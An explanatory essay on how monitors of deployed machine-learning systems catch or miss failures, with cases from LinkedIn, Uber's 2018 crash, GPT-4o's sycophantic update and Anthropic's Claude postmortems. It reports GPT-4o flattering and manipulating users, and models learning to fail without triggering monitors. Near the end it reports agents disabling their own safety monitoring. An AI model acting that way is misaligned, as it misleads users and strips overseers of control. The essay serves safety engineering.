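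*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares the inputs that differ from an image classifier's training data with the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. These sets can differ because a model can correctly classify an unusual image and misclassify an ordinary one.

The experiments covered 27 collections of unusual images and two types of network. The images showed objects outside the network's categories, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect anomaly detector. With unknown objects, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It missed more with altered images and attacks.

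The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a moderate change in brightness reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the altered images would have discarded four correct answers for each wrong one.

In everyday use, the share of missed errors could be far higher than 7%, because unusual inputs are normally rare. A network with 94% accuracy makes 600 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If a test adds 10,000 unknown objects, the network must get them all wrong, and an anomaly detector that flags only the unknown objects, and all of them, catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 unknown objects appear, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

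These were small image classifiers, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. But the distinction also appears in later work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes detecting unusual inputs as at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors". Badea and colleagues' chest X-ray monitor likewise raised alarms about internal changes that did not affect the classifier's answers.

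Developers should choose an anomaly detector by how many of the network's errors it catches, not by how well it recognises unusual data. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that these two criteria ranked them differently. They also found that one detector's average recall rose from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%, when it learned what is normal only from training images that the network had classified correctly.

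If an anomaly detector caught 30% of the shop's uncovered failures, the shop would detect 78% of its failures instead of 72%. But the detector's alerts would not indicate which failure to suspect, so staff would have to work out what might be wrong after every alert, including false alarms.

Reading random interactions is slower than anomaly detection but can also find failures that look ordinary. If staff read 200 interactions a week, they have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one in 1,000 within about 15 weeks. At the same rate, a failure that affects one in a million would take almost 300 years to find with the same probability. Random reading is therefore a good way to find common failures missing from the list of known ones, but detecting rare failures requires either a specific monitor or an unusual feature that an anomaly detector can pick up.

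### Failures that several safeguards share

A monitor that counts overpaid refunds shows zero when the agent has made no mistakes, but it may also show zero when the log server has crashed. To distinguish these cases, developers can have the monitor send a message every minute to a program on another machine, which raises an alarm if the messages stop.

A monitor can also keep running while it reads the wrong data, for example after an update renames the field for refund amounts. Its regular messages would continue, so developers should repeat their injected-failure tests from time to time after release.

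Adding monitors helps only if they do not all fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated, which means nine of the safeguards add nothing.

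Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the risk that every safeguard fails. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except for one fault that disables them all 1% of the time. The chance of complete failure is then about 1%, 100 million times higher than if the safeguards were fully independent. Improving the individual safeguards would barely reduce it.

Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety techniques, most of them training methods, against seven general ways they could fail. They judged that six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways. The comparison is exploratory and leaves out monitoring, so it does not show how often monitors fail together. However, training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's signal uninformative, because the model may learn to fail without triggering the alert.

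The shop could have a similar weakness if its refund limit, language-model judge and anomaly detector all use the agent's trace. If the payment tool writes $20 in the trace but sends $200, all three will miss the error, and so would a fourth monitor that used the same trace. A simple daily comparison with the payment provider's records would catch it. Before adding a monitor, developers can list the logs, models and machines that each existing one depends on and look for a source of evidence that none of them uses.

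## What monitors caught and missed in deployed systems

Most evidence about monitors comes from tests in which researchers chose the failures. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, only nine sources reported a test in live production. Of the 45 that presented a monitor without formal evaluation, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of monitoring tools. These sites tend to advertise usage. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but neither figure measures how many failures the software caught. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

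The monitors in the review also cover only parts of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a machine learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model, an agent's planning and tool use, the servers, and the application where people use the results. None of the 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. A fault can start in one layer and appear in another, so engineers may see a symptom but be unable to find its cause. Tracing faults to their cause was the most common difficulty in the review, reported in 31 sources.

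### Two catches at LinkedIn

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that LinkedIn had run on most of its models for over a year. The monitor computes daily statistics for each feature, such as the mean and the share of values that are neither missing nor a default. It tracks this share because a change in it often means that data has gone missing or changed format. A neural network forecasts each statistic from the previous two or four weeks, ignoring the latest three days so that it does not adapt to a fault that has just begun. If the actual value falls outside the forecast range and a second network rates it as a likely anomaly, the team that owns the model gets an email.

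In one case, the monitor detected a shift in nine features of a model in use. A redesign of the user interface had changed the format of the tracking data, so the model was missing features for some members and had become less accurate. The team retrained it on the new format, which Xu and colleagues say produced a significant gain for the business. In the other case, LinkedIn was gradually releasing a new model when the monitor found that several of the model's most important features had the same value for every member, because the live system was filling them with defaults. The team stopped the release until it had fixed this training-serving skew.

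Xu and colleagues also tested the monitor on more than 1,000 of LinkedIn's models. It caught all 18 real anomalies with a precision of 47%, which implies about 20 false alarms. Filtering out brief, mild or low-traffic anomalies raised precision to 50% but lowered recall to 94%, so it removed about three false alarms and one real anomaly. An anomaly counted as real only if a model's owners had identified worrying behaviour or acted on it. Problems that nobody noticed could not count as misses, so true recall was probably lower.

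Five standard forecasting methods, applied to the same statistics, caught 16 to 18 of the anomalies with 43% to 45% precision. The neural network was faster and slightly more precise, but most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing which statistics to record.

Naveed and colleagues also cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as an example of a live evaluation, but the test on real traffic measured only the increase in refusals, not how many harmful requests the classifiers caught.

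### The Uber crash of 2018

Accounts of failures are often more detailed than accounts of successes, because companies and investigators have to explain what went wrong. In an early example, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's page on the case, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's self-driving software was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting.

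The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software first classified her as a vehicle, as Fortune (2019) reported from the board's findings. The software then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and the braking system was not designed to avoid a collision that was already imminent (KPBS, 2019).

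The developers had therefore left an important case out of their design. A consistency assertion that an object must keep the same label could have raised an alarm without anyone having thought of that case, since it applies equally to pedestrians, animals and furniture. The alarm would have come only after a few label changes, but it might still have gained several seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 93 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it needs about 23 metres to brake to a stop.

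Even with an alarm, the operator or the software would also have had to respond usefully. The operator was the last safeguard, and Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the board's finding that she was looking away from the road for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone. Software could have braked without her, but labels also change for harmless objects, and braking hard at every change would be dangerous too. Uber later gave the board its own estimate, made with knowledge of the crash, that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

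### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable, a failure OpenAI had considered before the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

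Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the checks before release.

The tests that OpenAI did run gave good results. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. However, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval is likely to give it a high score for that flattery. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy more directly, for instance by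 presenting the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's and comparing the model's assessments.

The only warning before release came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

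By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from its review of early use and user feedback. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) attributes the reversal to widespread reports of excessive flattery. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases if testers judge that a model has behaviour problems, even when its metrics are good.

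OpenAI believes the update made the model more sycophantic because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough to catch the problem, even with a good measure of sycophancy.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's problem later that year lay in the software that runs its models. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

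- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- From late August, a compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error affected some users much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

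Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared.

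A small fault of this kind is hard to detect in an overall average. Suppose 10% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones are bad. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall share of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.08%. Engineers would have to grade about 1.1 million answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level. If 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 2,900 answers. If they graded the misrouted answers separately, they would need about 85.

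Anthropic might have been able to detect the routing error and the unexpected characters without grading any answers. A program could have compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it and raised an alarm when they didn't match, whatever the answer said. A rule that flags unexpected characters is nearly as simple, although it has to allow for users who ask for a translation into Thai. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

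The compiler bug would have been harder to anticipate. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip, and had written a workaround. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had been hiding a second bug. That bug appeared only in certain configurations. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

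Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the change that worsened the routing error, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The company said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. If each complaint had included the software version and server type, engineers could have compared complaint rates between servers without reading anybody's conversation.

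### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. Six months later, users again reported a decline that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the spring of 2026.

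On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code used, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. In internal tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users minded the decline more than Anthropic had expected, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. To save computation, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude increasingly forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Users noticed that it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside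 the company, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

This bug did have an effect that software could have measured. Claude Code normally reuses stored copies of earlier input to save money, and the deletions prevented this. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A monitor that compared the reuse of stored input in resumed and uninterrupted sessions might have found the fault sooner, even if nobody had predicted the forgetfulness.

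On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages short, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The measures Anthropic had promised in 2025 might not have caught these faults, because the servers and the model were working normally and the trouble was in the application built around them. This is an example of the gap between layers that Naveed and colleagues describe. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending reports or publishing reproducible examples. When critics said the company had not been open about the problems, it told Fortune (2026) that its account fully documented the causes.

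### Unlisted failures, poor signals and unheeded warnings

| Case | Had the developers anticipated it? | Evidence available early | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's changed tracking data | Yes, as a type of failure | Daily feature statistics | The monitor |
| Uber, 2018 | No | An object whose label kept changing | Nobody in time |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes | Testers' impressions | Some testers, then users |
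| Claude, 2025 | Partly | Server records and complaints | Users |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Partly | Complaints and unusual resource use | Users |

The Uber crash is the clearest case in which a failure the designers had not listed contributed, because the design did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The details of the Claude Code bug were also unexpected. But in both cases, a more general check could have detected a consequence of the failure, such as unstable labels or wasted computation. LinkedIn's monitor worked this way, so its developers needed to predict only that something would eventually interrupt the data, not that the user interface would be redesigned.

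Poor signals explain more of the two Claude cases. Anthropic knew that Claude's answers could get worse and tested for this, but the tests were too coarse or ran on the wrong version of the system. Injecting similar faults into a test copy could have exposed this weakness. GPT-4o had a different measurement problem, because user approval was a poor measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a warning and did not act on it correctly. OpenAI's testers expressed doubts before a release, and Anthropic received a burst of complaints on the day a change made matters worse. Such warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and a company with millions of users always receives complaints. A company could decide in advance that if several testers share a doubt, it will delay the release until someone has measured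 the suspected problem. This would delay some harmless updates, but the company would not have to weigh testers' impressions against favourable metrics.

A monitor can also fail because the system it watches interferes with it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

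### Why published incidents exaggerate the misses

Readers cannot use these cases to estimate how often monitors catch failures. If a monitor stops a bad update before release, users never see the problem and the company has little reason to write about it. Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 failures and their monitors catch 900. If the companies publish accounts of one in 100 caught failures and one in five missed ones, readers will find nine caught failures and 20 missed ones. They might conclude that monitors catch 31% of failures instead of 90%.

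Monitors reported most of the incidents in Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's generative AI services, which used an internal database that recorded the monitors' successes as well as their failures. Those incidents include outages, which are easier to detect than bad answers.

Research papers can have the opposite bias. Xu and colleagues, who built the LinkedIn monitor, chose to describe two "success stories" but gave no similar account of problems it missed. Company accounts, research papers and internal databases all omit failures that no person or monitor noticed.

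A more reliable estimate requires a record of every alert and what caused it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a system that keeps such records for medical models. In a pilot at an intensive care unit in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used pulse sensor readings to predict whether tetanus patients were getting worse. MedLog created a record whenever the predicted probability crossed 50%. The researchers sorted clinicians' feedback on the alerts into four categories: the disease was progressing, the patient had caught an infection in hospital, the patient was recovering, or the alert had no explanation. The recovery category was particularly useful because the model's training data included too little from recovering patients. With enough records, a hospital could calculate the precision of the alerts and see which kinds of false alarm were most common. It could not calculate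 recall, because MedLog would have no record of the declines the model missed.
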